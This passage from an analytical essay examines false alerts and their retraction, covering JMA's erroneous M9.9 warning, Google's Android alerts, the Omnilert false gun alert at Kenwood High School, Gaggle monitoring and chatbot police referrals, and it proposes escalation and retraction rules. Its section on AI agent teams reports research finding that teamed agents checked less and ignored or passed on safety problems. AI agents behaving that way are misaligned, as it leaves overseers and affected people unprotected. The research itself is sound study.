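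Akinai (2026), in *緊急地震速報の過大予測、2020年の再発防止機能が働かず 気象庁が謝罪*, traced the warning to two errors, using the three statements JMA published that day. The software calculated the magnitude as if the earthquake were in the Pacific east of Kamchatka, then predicted the shaking as if an earthquake of that magnitude were near the Kuril Islands. Both locations were wrong, and JMA said the two calculations should have used the same one.

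The reason this matters is easiest to see in a simplified magnitude formula:

magnitude = log₁₀(measured ground motion) + a × log₁₀(distance to the source) + constant

Ground motion weakens with distance, so the magnitude formula adds a correction that grows with the earthquake's assumed distance. If a is 1.7, tripling that distance raises the magnitude by about 0.8. The software then subtracts for distance when it forecasts shaking. If both steps use the same wrong location, much of the error cancels out, and the forecast stays close to what the seismometers measured. If the first step uses a distant location and the second a nearer one, the software adds a large correction and subtracts only a small one, so it forecasts too much shaking.

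The other error was in the choice of stations. JMA had made a similar mistake on 30 July 2020, when a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck near the remote island of Torishima. The software used data from a station more than 800 km from the source, estimated a magnitude of 7.3 and warned the Tokyo region and several others. No station in Japan recorded even intensity 1. JMA then restricted the magnitude calculation to stations within 700 km of the source.

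That rule was not working on 16 October 2026. Kamchatka is so far from Japan that the rule would probably have excluded nearly every station, leaving the software little basis for estimating a magnitude. JMA restored the rule at about 9:30 that evening, ran the same earthquake through the system and found that it no longer produced a warning. So the rule would have prevented the false alert even with the two locations still mismatched.

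On 17 November, JMA announced that it had repaired both defects. News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* reported that a programming defect had allowed the calculations to use different locations, and that human error during a system update had let the distant data back in. The error had therefore undone the correct fix JMA made in 2020.

### The retraction and its effects

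JMA withdrew the warning at 12:48 after judging it clearly excessive, according to *気象庁、緊急地震速報の取り消しで「サイバー攻撃」を否定 原因は調査中* (Umebayashi, 2026). JMA had canceled forecasts before, most recently on 7 March 2026, but this was the first public warning it had canceled since the public service began in 2007.

JMA's rules hardly allow it to withdraw a warning, which may be why it had not done so earlier. Akinai writes that JMA cancels a warning only if something other than an earthquake, such as lightning, triggered it. If an earthquake happened but the shaking was weaker than expected, the warning stands. By that rule, the October warning should have stood, since there was an earthquake, but JMA withdrew it and later called it erroneous.

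Withdrawing the alert was the right decision, and the rule needs changing. If retractions are allowed only when no earthquake occurred, most of ShakeAlert's earlier false events could not have been retracted either, because they were real earthquakes that the system had located badly. The better test is whether the people who got the alert were in the danger it described.

The cancellation came after eight minutes, too late to be of much use to most people. S waves travel about 1,900 km in that time, so a real earthquake in the Kuril Islands would already have shaken most of the area under the warning. People who had taken cover could tell that they had felt no strong shaking, but they didn't know why or whether it was still coming. JMA was slow to publish a location or magnitude, according to Li and Chen (2026), in *日本气象厅就错发紧急地震预警致歉*. It was also hard to check other sources. Kim (2026),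 in *"열도 붕괴 수준" 日 '9.9 초대형 강진' 경보에 '혼비백산'…8분만에 취소*, reported that so many people went online at once that feeds on X stopped loading for a while and Yahoo's search became unavailable.

Metropolis reported that Central Japan Railway's earthquake protection system cut power to the Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed line from Tokyo to Osaka, between Shin-Yokohama and Toyohashi. Service in both directions was suspended until 12:55, seven minutes after the warning was withdrawn.

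Some phones announced the cancellation with the same chime as the original warning, and people complained on social media. Kim quotes a user who asked the agency not to make a sound when it cancels. The chime probably got people to look at the message, which a silent notice might not have done. But Japanese residents have learned to take cover when they hear it, so the retraction briefly worked as a second alert. A different sound would have drawn attention without prompting people to take cover.

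The false warning never reached customers of NTT Docomo, one of Japan's main phone carriers. Akinai (2026), in *ドコモ端末に緊急地震速報が届かず 総務相「他社にも必要な対応を促す」*, reported Docomo's explanation that its system could not process the incoming data because the format was partly different. Docomo has since fixed the fault, which would have been just as likely to block a real warning, and the communications ministry planned to have the four other carriers check their systems.

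### What the 2016 safeguards should have caught

JMA's software had already produced an absurd magnitude on 1 August 2016, when the power supply failed at a seismometer in Futtsu, near Tokyo, and the instrument's output jumped. The software calculated a magnitude 9.1 earthquake in Tokyo Bay and predicted shaking of intensity 7 over a wide area. It sent only a forecast intended for specialist providers, but smartphone apps passed it on to their users.

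JMA canceled that forecast after 15 seconds, which suggests that software largely handled the cancellation. The error was simple to detect because a single station had reported enormous shaking while nearby stations recorded nothing, and a program can test for that. In October 2026, many stations really had recorded an earthquake, so that test might not have helped, and someone had to notice that the estimated size was impossible.

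JMA's *緊急地震速報（予報）の誤情報の発表への対処策について* (2016) announced two changes to the software. The software would discard ground motions too large for any earthquake to produce, and would cap the magnitude so that it could not predict excessive shaking. JMA also kept 15 other stations with the same kind of power supply out of use until the changes were ready. This was good practice, because the same fault could well have appeared in them.

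The first change could not have stopped the 2026 warning, because the seismometers were recording real ground motion from a distant earthquake and the error came in later calculations. But the limit on magnitude should have stopped it. The largest earthquake recorded by instruments, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a magnitude 9.9 earthquake would release about four times as much energy.

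JMA's 2016 notice does not give a figure for the limit, and neither of the two defects it announced in November 2026 involves the limit. JMA may have set it at 9.9 or higher, it may not have applied to this calculation, or it may have stopped working, as the 700 km rule did. JMA should explain which, because the two repairs do not settle the question.

How the software applies a magnitude limit matters as much as the limit's value. If it only lowers an estimate of 9.9 to 9.5, it still predicts a catastrophe and warns half the country. It would do better to treat an impossible result as a sign that the calculation has gone wrong and that every other number from it is suspect.

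At 8:45 a.m. on 8 June 2026, JMA's software issued a forecast for a magnitude 5.4 earthquake in northern Miyagi, with shaking of up to intensity 4. No earthquake in Japan produced even intensity 1 at that time. JMA's *配信資料に関するお知らせ* (2026) explains that the software had picked up waves from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake that struck near the Philippines about seven minutes earlier. JMA said it would look into better ways to recognize distant earthquakes.

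Four months later, another distant earthquake set off the magnitude 9.9 warning. In June the software had mistaken distant waves for a small local earthquake, while in October it placed the earthquake outside the Japanese mainland but greatly overestimated its magnitude. Fixing the first error would not necessarily have fixed the second. But if the faulty update had already happened, a team that checked every step where a distant earthquake could mislead the software might have noticed that the 700 km rule was off.

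### Google's Android alerts

Google's earthquake alerts use Android phones as seismometers. When a stationary phone starts to shake, it sends a signal to Google's servers, which search for an earthquake that would explain which phones shook and when. This system also seems to rely mainly on physical rules and statistics. A single phone measures shaking poorly, so the system needs many of them.

On 14 February 2025, the system sent people in southeastern Brazil, including São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro, an alert for an earthquake that had not happened. Google said the system had detected signals from phones near the coast of São Paulo state. Google apologized and switched the alerts off in Brazil while it investigated.

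This was a reasonable trade-off in Brazil, where damaging earthquakes are rare, but it would be hard to defend in a country such as Türkiye or Japan.

False alerts seem to be uncommon overall. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Allen et al., 2025, *Science*) reports three among 1,279 events that led to alerts, or about 1 in 430. The most comparable figure for ShakeAlert is 1 in 95, counting only alerts with no earthquake behind them. The paper covers the Android system's first three years, which ended before the alert in Brazil.

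Two of the three false alerts came from thunderstorms, and the third came from a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once. One clap of thunder can shake thousands of phones together, so even a very large number of sensors doesn't protect against a cause that reaches all of them.

### Inputs that fail together

The software that prepares the data can also contain a shared fault. On 18 August 2025, a magnitude 4.6 earthquake struck off central Japan, and JMA's forecasts briefly put it at 6.4. JMA's *令和７年８月18日08時33分の遠州灘の地震における緊急地震速報の処理について* (2025) traces the error to a rule for handling bad readings at two seabed stations. Each station measures both velocity and acceleration. If either reading went outside a set range, the software held both at their last values for several seconds.

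The software calculates magnitude from how far the ground moved, which it gets by adding up acceleration twice over. Real shaking goes back and forth, so most of it cancels. A constant value never cancels, and the apparent movement grows with the square of the time:

apparent movement = ½ × acceleration × time²

An acceleration of 0.1 m/s² held for four seconds gives a displacement of 0.8 m, which is very large for a small earthquake. Both stations failed in the same way at the same moment because they followed the same rule, which was a safeguard against bad data. JMA corrected the range and put the two stations back into use a week later.

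Agreement between stations can also mislead when real signals have different causes. JMA lists many overestimates from the aftershocks of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, when its software merged separate earthquakes that struck at almost the same time. In August 2013, it combined a magnitude 2.3 earthquake in Wakayama with noise from a seabed instrument. In January 2018, the Tokyo region got a public warning for a magnitude 6.4 earthquake that was really two, of magnitudes 4.4 and 3.9, in different parts of the country, as The Japan Times (2018) reported. The stations were working properly, but their readings were wrongly combined.

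The table compares five of these false alerts. JMA had never withdrawn a public warning before October 2026, so it must not have withdrawn the warnings of 2018 and 2020.

| False alert | What misled the software | Was there an earthquake? | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, August 2016 (forecast) | A power fault at one station | No | After 15 seconds |
| Japan, January 2018 (warning) | Two earthquakes merged into one | Yes, two small ones | Never |
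| Japan, July 2020 (warning) | A station more than 800 km away | Yes, far from the area warned | Never |
| ShakeAlert, December 2025 | A line fault, a broken instrument and city noise | No | "Moments later" on the website |
| Japan, October 2026 (warning) | Distant stations and two different locations | Yes, near Kamchatka | After about 8 minutes |

The operators withdrew alerts fastest when there had been no earthquake at all, partly because of JMA's rule and partly because the evidence is clearer in those cases. AI monitors will probably show the same pattern. An alert should be easier to withdraw when there is no trace of the reported attack than when the model mistook a real but harmless event for an attack.

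Correlated inputs are likely to be common in AI monitoring too. A company might run three AI monitors on one stream of logs and require two to agree. If a fault corrupts the stream, all three may raise the alarm together, as the stations behind the Reno line did. Monitors built on the same model could share errors even when they read separate data.

### Updates and plausibility checks

The 700 km rule failed because nobody noticed that an update had disabled it. The Torishima earthquake had produced a false warning before the rule existed and should not have produced one afterwards, so replaying it was an obvious test. Running that test after every update would probably have exposed the mistake before it reached the public. JMA did run this kind of test on the evening of 16 October, but by then it was checking the repair.

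This lesson applies even more to learned models. JMA could identify both errors within hours because engineers can inspect its software's explicit steps one at a time. Retraining a model can change its response to many kinds of input at once, and a resulting error may not trace to any single line of code. Operators who can't inspect the change have to rely even more on testing it.

Simple checks could have caught the October warning even with both defects in place. The software could have compared the two locations and stopped when they differed. It could also have compared the magnitude with the largest earthquake on record. Neither check needs more data, and neither would have noticeably delayed warnings. They would also work on an AI monitor, because a program can reject an impossible output without information about how the model produced it.

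A plausibility check may block the warning for a real disaster larger than any before it, when people need the warning most. If a calculation looks implausible, it is safer to fall back on evidence that does not depend on it. Japan already has such evidence. Since 2018, JMA has also used a method that skips the location and magnitude and predicts shaking from what nearby instruments are already measuring. On 16 October 2026, those instruments were measuring almost no shaking. If the software had relied on them once the estimated magnitude passed 9.5, it would probably have sent no warning. In a real earthquake of that size, it could still have warned the areas next to those already shaking.

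## Who should confirm an AI monitor's alert before anyone acts

Earthquake warnings go out unchecked because a person would take too long to approve them. Most AI monitors watch for slower dangers, such as a gun on a school camera or a suicidal message to a chatbot, so someone usually has at least a minute or two to check the alert first. The check does little good if other people act without waiting for it. On 20 October 2025, reviewers in Baltimore County, Maryland, canceled a false gun alert at Kenwood High School within about two minutes. Armed police arrived 17 minutes later and handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been holding a bag of Doritos.

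### The escalation ladder

The table lists several ways an operator can respond to an AI monitor's alert, ordered so that each step brings in people with more power to act. This order is inferred from cases like Kenwood, and researchers have not tested it as a protocol.

| Step | What a false alert does | What a retraction can repair | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the alert | Adds an entry to a log | Nearly everything | The monitor's score |
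| Ask a person to review it | Takes up time and may expose private writing to a stranger | Most of the harm | The monitor's score, with a threshold that reviewers can keep up with |
| Notify those responsible, such as a parent or principal | Causes alarm and may reveal a secret | The alarm, but not the disclosure | A reviewer's agreement |
| Call emergency services | Can lead to a search at gunpoint or a forced hospital stay | Very little once officers arrive | A reviewer's agreement and specific signs of imminent danger |
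| Warn the public | Can make thousands of people flee or hide | Little, and only for people who get the correction | Confirmation from a source independent of the monitor |

A step is worth taking when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the condition is p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm, which rearranges to:

p > harm of acting on a false alert ÷ (harm of acting on a false alert + benefit of acting on a true one)

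Suppose a needless talk with a school counselor does 1 unit of harm and a needed one does 20 units of good. The talk is worthwhile if the probability that it's needed is above about 5%. If a needless visit from armed police does 50 units of harm and a needed one does 100 units of good, that probability has to be above about 33%. These numbers are made up, but the required probability rises whenever the harm grows by a larger factor than the benefit, which is likely when a step is hard to undo.

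Sending the police to a possible school shooting immediately, instead of after a short review, gets them there two minutes sooner. The benefit to put into the formula is what they would gain from those two minutes, rather than the full harm of a shooting. Arriving sooner could save lives if there is a shooter, but if only 1 alert in 100 is real, the police would make 99 needless armed visits for each time they reached a real shooting sooner. During the review, staff can take precautions that are easy to reverse, such as locking doors or asking officers to stand by.

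### How a canceled alert brought police to Kenwood

The Kenwood alert came from Omnilert, a company whose software searches school camera footage for guns. Omnilert's staff review what the software flags and forward some of it to the school district. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff should then either validate the alert and call the police, or cancel it, which ends the process. Principals and some other employees receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

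Omnilert's alert arrived at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 the district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a school safety facilitator from the county police had reviewed and canceled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. School hours were over, so the officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

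Early coverage, such as ABC7's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025), described police handcuffing one student, Taki Allen. Allen and three friends sued in November 2026. According to their complaint, as summarized in Simpson's *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (2026), eight officers ran at the boys, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four. The officers had not seen the cancellation.

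The principal had not seen the cancellation either, according to findings by Maryland's inspector general for education reported by The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image, which on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police personnel said that officers had already cleared the school grounds.

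The district had therefore solved the problem that Hawaii and Ontario had not. Its reviewers had the authority to retract the alert, knew how to do it, and did it in about two minutes, which is an excellent result by the usual measure, time to correction. The retraction still failed because it depended on recipients noticing it. Operators should also measure how many recipients have seen a correction and how many acted on the alert after it was withdrawn.

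Once the principal passed the alert on, it was no longer linked to its retraction. According to the lawsuit, the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original footage. A screenshot doesn't update when an alert is retracted, and a phone call to a precinct has no status field, though message formats for alerts can include one. The patrol officers were then responding to what sounded like a new report of an armed person. At least one of them seems to have known where it came from, since the complaint quotes an officer saying "It's the Omnilert" after the search. If the officers had called the district's safety office on the way, they would probably have learned that reviewers had dismissed the alert before the principal reported it.

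A retraction works only if people have to see it before they can act on the alert. Software should open any link to a canceled alert on the cancellation notice, show the image only afterwards, and keep the notice visible when someone zooms in. Software cannot ensure this alone, so a resource officer or dispatcher who receives a report based on an AI monitor's alert should also ask for the alert's identifier and check its current status before sending anyone.

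This rule needs an exception for new evidence, since reviewers can wrongly dismiss a real gun. A principal who sees a gun through the window should call the police even if reviewers have dismissed the alert. At Kenwood the principal had only the image that three trained people had already judged harmless.

According to The Banner, a district spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by contacting the resource officer, then clarified that administrators were supposed to work directly with the central security staff. If the spokesperson could get the procedure wrong with days to look into it, a principal looking at an image of a possible gun on a phone could easily get it wrong too.

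### Review before notification or alongside it

In Baltimore County, Omnilert's staff checked the image before the district received it, but the district reviewed it while notifications were going out. Fifteen people, five from the school system and ten from the police department, received the Kenwood alert while that review was just starting or still under way.

Sending an alert to everyone while it is still being reviewed saves time when the danger is real, but it also means that every false alert reaches everyone, and every retraction must too. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the alerts sent to Baltimore County staff required a call to the police. If each alert went to 15 people, 100 alerts would produce 1,500 notifications, and fewer than 15 of those would be about an alert that required a call to the police. Each of the others could lead someone to act on an alert that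 needed no action.

If the district had reviewed the alert first, the principal would never have received it. Review would have delayed each real alert by about two minutes, assuming a reviewer was available. Reviewers may not be available at night or when several alerts arrive at once, so a system that requires review first needs a time limit. If nobody has validated or canceled the alert within, say, 90 seconds, it should go to the next person on a short list.

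The better method depends on how quickly the danger develops and on what the recipients can do. For a message about suicide in a homework file, waiting ten minutes for a reviewer will usually do little harm. For a possible gun, it may make sense to notify a principal immediately but authorize only precautions, such as keeping students indoors, until a reviewer confirms the alert. Baltimore County's arrangement was riskier because people who received alerts only for awareness could in practice start an armed response.

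### Parkville and the changes since

Omnilert raised another false alert in the county in November 2025, at Parkville High School. According to Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025), police responded around 5 p.m. on a Friday, searched the school and found no threat. The principal told families that a police supervisor had requested the search "out of an abundance of caution". Staff moved students to a supervised area in the meantime.

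This was a better response than Kenwood's, since moving students is disruptive but easy to reverse. It also suggests that the police could still escalate on their own judgment. Patch did not report whether the district's reviewers had validated the alert before the supervisor asked for a search. If they had canceled it, the cancellation again did not stop people from acting on the alert. If they had validated it, the district's last check before police involvement failed to catch a false alert.

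The Banner reported that after Kenwood, the district told administrators to take any concerns to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. The police reminded resource officers of their after-hours procedures. The district said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. The inspector general could not verify the original training because nobody had produced attendance logs.

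The inspector general recommended training staff twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and replacing text messages with Omnilert's app so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The district agreed to adopt them. Sending alerts to fewer people is probably the most useful change, because it works even when staff forget their training. The app could help if it displays cancellations prominently, but a principal could still send someone a screenshot.

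The district still stood by the system after the students sued, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). The students have asked the court to stop the district and the police from using Omnilert until they have adequate verification procedures and training.

### Why reviewers approve too readily

Omnilert's staff saw the Kenwood image and forwarded it, though they reject most of what they see. Matthews (2026) reported in *What is Omnilalert?* that the inspector general found the company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. If that rate and the police figure cover the same alerts, about 100 of every 2,500 flagged objects reached the district and fewer than one required the police.

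The students' lawsuit calls more than 99% of the alerts false, a stronger claim than the inspector general made. Some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Still, nearly all the alerts that Omnilert's reviewers approved turned out not to need the police.

One likely reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to the lawsuit, the software gave the Kenwood image a 90% probability of showing a gun. A reviewer who sees that number before the picture may look for a gun shape and find one. If the number measures only how much the object resembles a gun, it also leaves out the base rate, which is low because students rarely carry guns at football practice. The county's figures make it hard to read 90% as the chance that police are needed, although one wrong alert doesn't prove that the software is miscalibrated.

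Blame probably matters as much as the number. A reviewer who dismisses an alert about a real gun could share responsibility for deaths, while one who forwards an alert about a bag of chips can expect someone else to catch the mistake. After Kenwood, Omnilert told reporters that its process had "functioned as intended". That is reasonable from the company's position, because its task was to pass a possible threat to people who could check it. But each reviewer who forwards a doubtful case makes the next person's task harder.

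The Kenwood record doesn't show whether Omnilert's staff trusted the 90% figure, which would be automation bias, or doubted it and forwarded the image anyway because that was their job, which would be deliberate caution. To reduce automation bias, an operator can hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a judgment, and can ask the reviewer to describe what the object looks like. The remedy for deliberate caution is to set a clearer rule about which cases to forward and to tell reviewers what happened in the cases they approved.

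Reviewers can also cancel real alerts. A district employee who cancels nearly every alert may come to expect that the next one is false too, much as Axelsson feared for security officers. Operators could measure how often reviewers wrongly confirm or cancel alerts by mixing staged images of guns and harmless objects into their normal work. People can also trust a monitor too much when it has raised no alert. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 has sued Omnilert, alleging that its software was running and failed to detect the handgun before the shooting began.

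### Measured false alerts in students' writing

AI monitors that read students' writing usually leave more time for review than gun detectors do. Gaggle, a company whose software monitors what students write and store on school accounts, alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. The Associated Press obtained the data through a public records request, and its analysis appeared in Fortune (2025). School officials judged almost two thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework.

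That works out to about 80 false alerts a month, and homework causes about a quarter of them. Many of these should be easy to resolve, because a teacher can recognize an essay assignment in seconds. A reviewer with access to the assignment could cancel the alert before anyone spoke to the student or called a parent.

Lawrence's share of useful alerts, about a third, isn't comparable to Baltimore County's figure of under 1%, because Baltimore County's includes only alerts that required the police, while an alert in Lawrence could be a real issue if a student merely needed some help. Neither figure covers the dangers that the software missed. The officials also decided for themselves which alerts were "non-issues", and they may have dismissed some students who were in trouble.

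Reviewers can confirm an alert only if they can see what caused it. According to EFF, a digital rights group, administrators in Lawrence called in nearly a whole photography class about pictures that Gaggle had labeled as nudity, because the software did not show them what it had found. All the students involved said their photos contained no nudity. The administrators had to question students when they should have been able to check the flagged pictures themselves.

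The companies don't publish their false alert rates, so outsiders can learn them only where schools track the data. Gaggle has told school districts that it saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. EFF objects that Gaggle designed the measure itself. The number also depends on a guess about what would have happened without each alert, and Gaggle has a clear interest in guessing high because it sells the alerts.

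Some schools must do more than review an alert internally. Futurism reported that states such as Tennessee and Florida legally require schools to inform the police when a student hints at violence. In Polk County, Florida, Gaggle flagged about 500 students over four years, and authorities arrested or involuntarily hospitalized at least 72 of them, or about one in seven. This share gives an idea of how often flagging a student's writing can lead to an arrest or hospitalization that a retraction can't undo. It is not a false alert rate, because some of the 72 may have been in real danger.

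### When a chatbot company tells families or the police

Chatbot companies face the same decisions but know less about the people involved. A school can ask a teacher about a worrying essay, but a company reviewing a chat may know little beyond what the user typed. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now uses several steps of the ladder.

The mildest steps change only how the chatbot behaves. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be more careful with information that someone could misuse if recent chats showed warning signs of violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the company also said it was working on automated ways to intervene earlier. OpenAI also planned to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence. These measures are good first responses to a doubtful alert, because if the alert is wrong, the user loses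 only an answer or a conversation and nobody else is involved.

OpenAI can also notify someone close to the user. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can get a notice when there are signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026) describes an optional feature, introduced in May 2026, that lets adults name one trusted person whom the company may notify. For these trusted contacts, at least, OpenAI sends a notice only after automated systems and trained reviewers detect talk of self-harm that raises a serious safety concern.

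Letting adults choose the recipient avoids one of the worst effects of a false alert, which is telling the wrong person. Teenagers with linked accounts don't have that choice, and even a justified alert can expose them to harm. According to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday, an LGBTQ+ advocate said that a Gaggle alert about self-harm in Durham, North Carolina, led to a student being outed to their family. Records from schools in Vancouver, Washington, show that monitoring potentially outed at least six students to school officials. After a retraction, a parent may no longer believe that their child is suicidal, but they will still know what the child wrote.

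Referral to the police is the most serious step OpenAI has disclosed. The company reported more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company gave no baseline for judging that number, and the post had no breakdown either. Outsiders cannot tell whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing how many chats reviewers examined and how many referrals proved justified.

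OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The report would be much more useful if it included how many referrals police found to be mistaken, whether OpenAI sent police a retraction when it learned of an error, and how long the retraction took.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has made such referrals. It reported two conversations to the police within six weeks in late 2026, one involving an alleged threat against its chief executive. Brinsa (2026) pointed out in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company had published no threshold for either referral. A written standard is more important when a company is the target of a threat, because it then has a strong reason to call the police quickly.

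### Tumbler Ridge and the case for escalating earlier

The strongest pressure for earlier referrals has come from a deadly school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In September 2026, the province sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company had flagged ChatGPT conversations linked to the shooting but failed to warn the police. The suit also alleges that OpenAI did not deliver promised safety reforms, despite public apologies from its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported that the province's attorney general then asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable.

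If the allegation is right, the monitor detected the danger and the failure came at escalation, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped. The dispute is about whether the people who had the alert should have escalated it. In the Kenwood case, by contrast, someone escalated an alert that reviewers had already dismissed.

The case for escalating earlier is that a missed danger can end in a shooting or a suicide, which nobody can reverse, while the police can apologize for a needless visit. A chatbot company may also be the only one that has seen a warning sign, because people sometimes type things they would not tell a friend. OpenAI cites expert guidance that lists social connection among the most important protections against suicide, so messaging a trusted friend early could do some good even if the user was in less danger than the reviewers thought.

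One argument against a lower threshold is that very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, so lowering the threshold mostly adds false alerts. Each false alert can expose a secret or bring armed officers to someone's door, as happened at Kenwood. Users who learn that their chats may reach the police might also stop confiding in the chatbot, and the company would then lose the warning signs it hoped to catch. This last effect is plausible, but the school and chatbot cases don't measure it.

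Tumbler Ridge can't settle the argument alone, because it is one case, and people now judge it knowing the outcome. To judge the threshold fairly, a court or regulator would need to know what OpenAI's reviewers saw at the time and how many users with similar chats never hurt anyone. If 1 in 10 such users turned violent, failing to call the police would be very hard to defend. If 1 in 100,000 did, calling the police about all of them would mean 99,999 mistaken referrals for each correct one.

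The evidence so far makes a good case for taking the milder steps earlier, but a much weaker case for going to the police earlier. More restrictive answers, human review and a message to a contact the user chose in advance are reasonable even at a fairly low probability of a real threat, because a mistake does limited harm. A police referral should depend on details that distinguish a plan from a fantasy, such as a named target, a date or access to a weapon.

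Companies also have an option between calling the police and closing the case. A reviewer who decides against a referral can keep the case open and note what would change the decision, so that if the user later mentions buying a gun, the same reviewer sees that message alongside the earlier ones. A decision not to escalate can be as wrong as an alert, so the company needs a way to correct it too.

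### Who owns a retraction when several agents share the watch

Companies increasingly use teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. One agent might watch the data, another investigate, and others write and send the alert. If the alert turns out to be wrong, each agent could leave the retraction to another.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with cooperative teams on software and consulting tasks, using agents individually trained to behave safely. The teams could act less safely than a single agent, and much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them to someone else.

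The idea comes from research in the 1960s, when psychologists studying bystanders found that a person is less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Sociologists later used similar ideas to explain disasters in large organizations. The idea also fits some of what happened in the alert cases. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, and the district's account does not describe anyone checking that they had all seen the cancellation.

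In the experiments in *Aligning AI Teams*, group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. Earlier work by Naumov and Tao (2025) led to a similar recommendation, that giving one agent authority over the outcome can keep responsibility from becoming too diffuse. *Aligning AI Teams* notes that the earlier work used a different notion of diffusion and does not predict the newer results, so the agreement is encouraging but does not confirm either finding.

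The experiments did not involve alerts or retractions, but by inference they suggest that every AI monitor's alert should have one named owner from the moment an agent raises it. The owner keeps looking for evidence against the alert until the case closes, and has the authority and the duty to retract it. Any other agent that finds such evidence sends it to the owner, who must accept or reject it within a set time.

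The alert's owner should probably not be the agent that raised it, since a model may repeat its original mistake when it judges its own output. For alerts that could reach the police or the public, the owner should be a person, or an agent that answers to a named person on duty. Any agent should be able to pause escalation for a minute or two while the owner looks at new evidence, because a short pause is much easier to reverse than a retraction. The time limit has to be strict, or one faulty agent could hold up a real warning indefinitely.

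A single owner can crash, lose its connection or be busy with another alert, so the system should name a deputy in advance and transfer the case automatically if the owner misses a deadline. The deputy needs the owner's authority as well as the information about the case. Otherwise it could end up like Ontario's duty officers, who knew their alert was false but had to wait for permission to say so.

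## Deciding when to withdraw an alert

The owner of an alert has to decide how much doubt is enough to withdraw it. Withdrawing a tsunami warning too late keeps people on a hillside unnecessarily, and withdrawing it too early can send them back into the path of a wave. Comparing the harm from these mistakes gives a simple rule, but applying it requires a trustworthy estimate of the probability that the danger is real. The agencies that withdrew tsunami warnings in Chile in 2010 and at Palu, Indonesia, in 2018 did not have one.

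### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss that protective action would avoid, and C the cost of that action. Without an alert, the expected loss is pL. With an alert, people pay C whether or not the danger arrives. Alerting is worthwhile when:

pL > C, which means p > C ÷ L

The formula for the escalation ladder included the harm of acting only when the alert was false. This formula includes it whether the alert is true or false, which fits an evacuation better.

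*Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) gives the same rule for protecting roads against ice, provided the forecast is perfectly calibrated. *The transformer earthquake alerting model* (2020) also treats calibration as essential for choosing thresholds, but not sufficient. A model that always gave the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because no evidence would move its estimate across a threshold.

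The right threshold depends on the recipient. *Quantifying the Value of Real-time Geodetic Constraints for Earthquake Early Warning* (2019) describes each user by the ratio of the damage (L) to the cost of avoiding it (C). A railway has a high ratio because slowing a train costs little compared with a derailment, so it can tolerate many false alerts. A factory that loses a day's production whenever it stops may need a much higher probability before it acts.

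Once the alert is out, people have already paid some of the cost. Let c be the remaining cost of staying protected, and s the cost of the reversal itself, including the confusion it causes. Keeping the alert costs c. Retracting it costs s, plus the expected loss pL in case the danger is real after all. The system should retract when:

pL + s < c, which means p < (c − s) ÷ L

Suppose an evacuation avoids a loss of 1,000 units if the danger is real. Moving people out costs 5 units, and keeping them out for an hour costs 15 (0.25 a minute). C is 20, so the alert threshold is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%. Once everyone is out, only the cost of keeping them out remains, so c is 15. If the reversal costs 5 units, the retraction threshold is (15 − 5) ÷ 1,000, or 1%.

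### Why the two thresholds should differ

An estimated probability usually fluctuates as data come in. Suppose it runs 2.1%, 1.8%, 2.2%, 1.7% and 2.3% over five minutes. A system with a single threshold of 2% would send three alerts and two retractions. A system that alerts at 2% and retracts at 1% would send one alert and keep it in force. Many thermostats use the same method, turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one.

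The width of the gap is (C − c + s) ÷ L, which is 1 percentage point in the example. Half of it comes from the 5 units people have already spent on leaving, and half from the 5 units a reversal would cost. Between the thresholds, the right action depends on what the system has already done. At 1.5%, the system should keep its alert if it has already issued one, but should not issue one otherwise.

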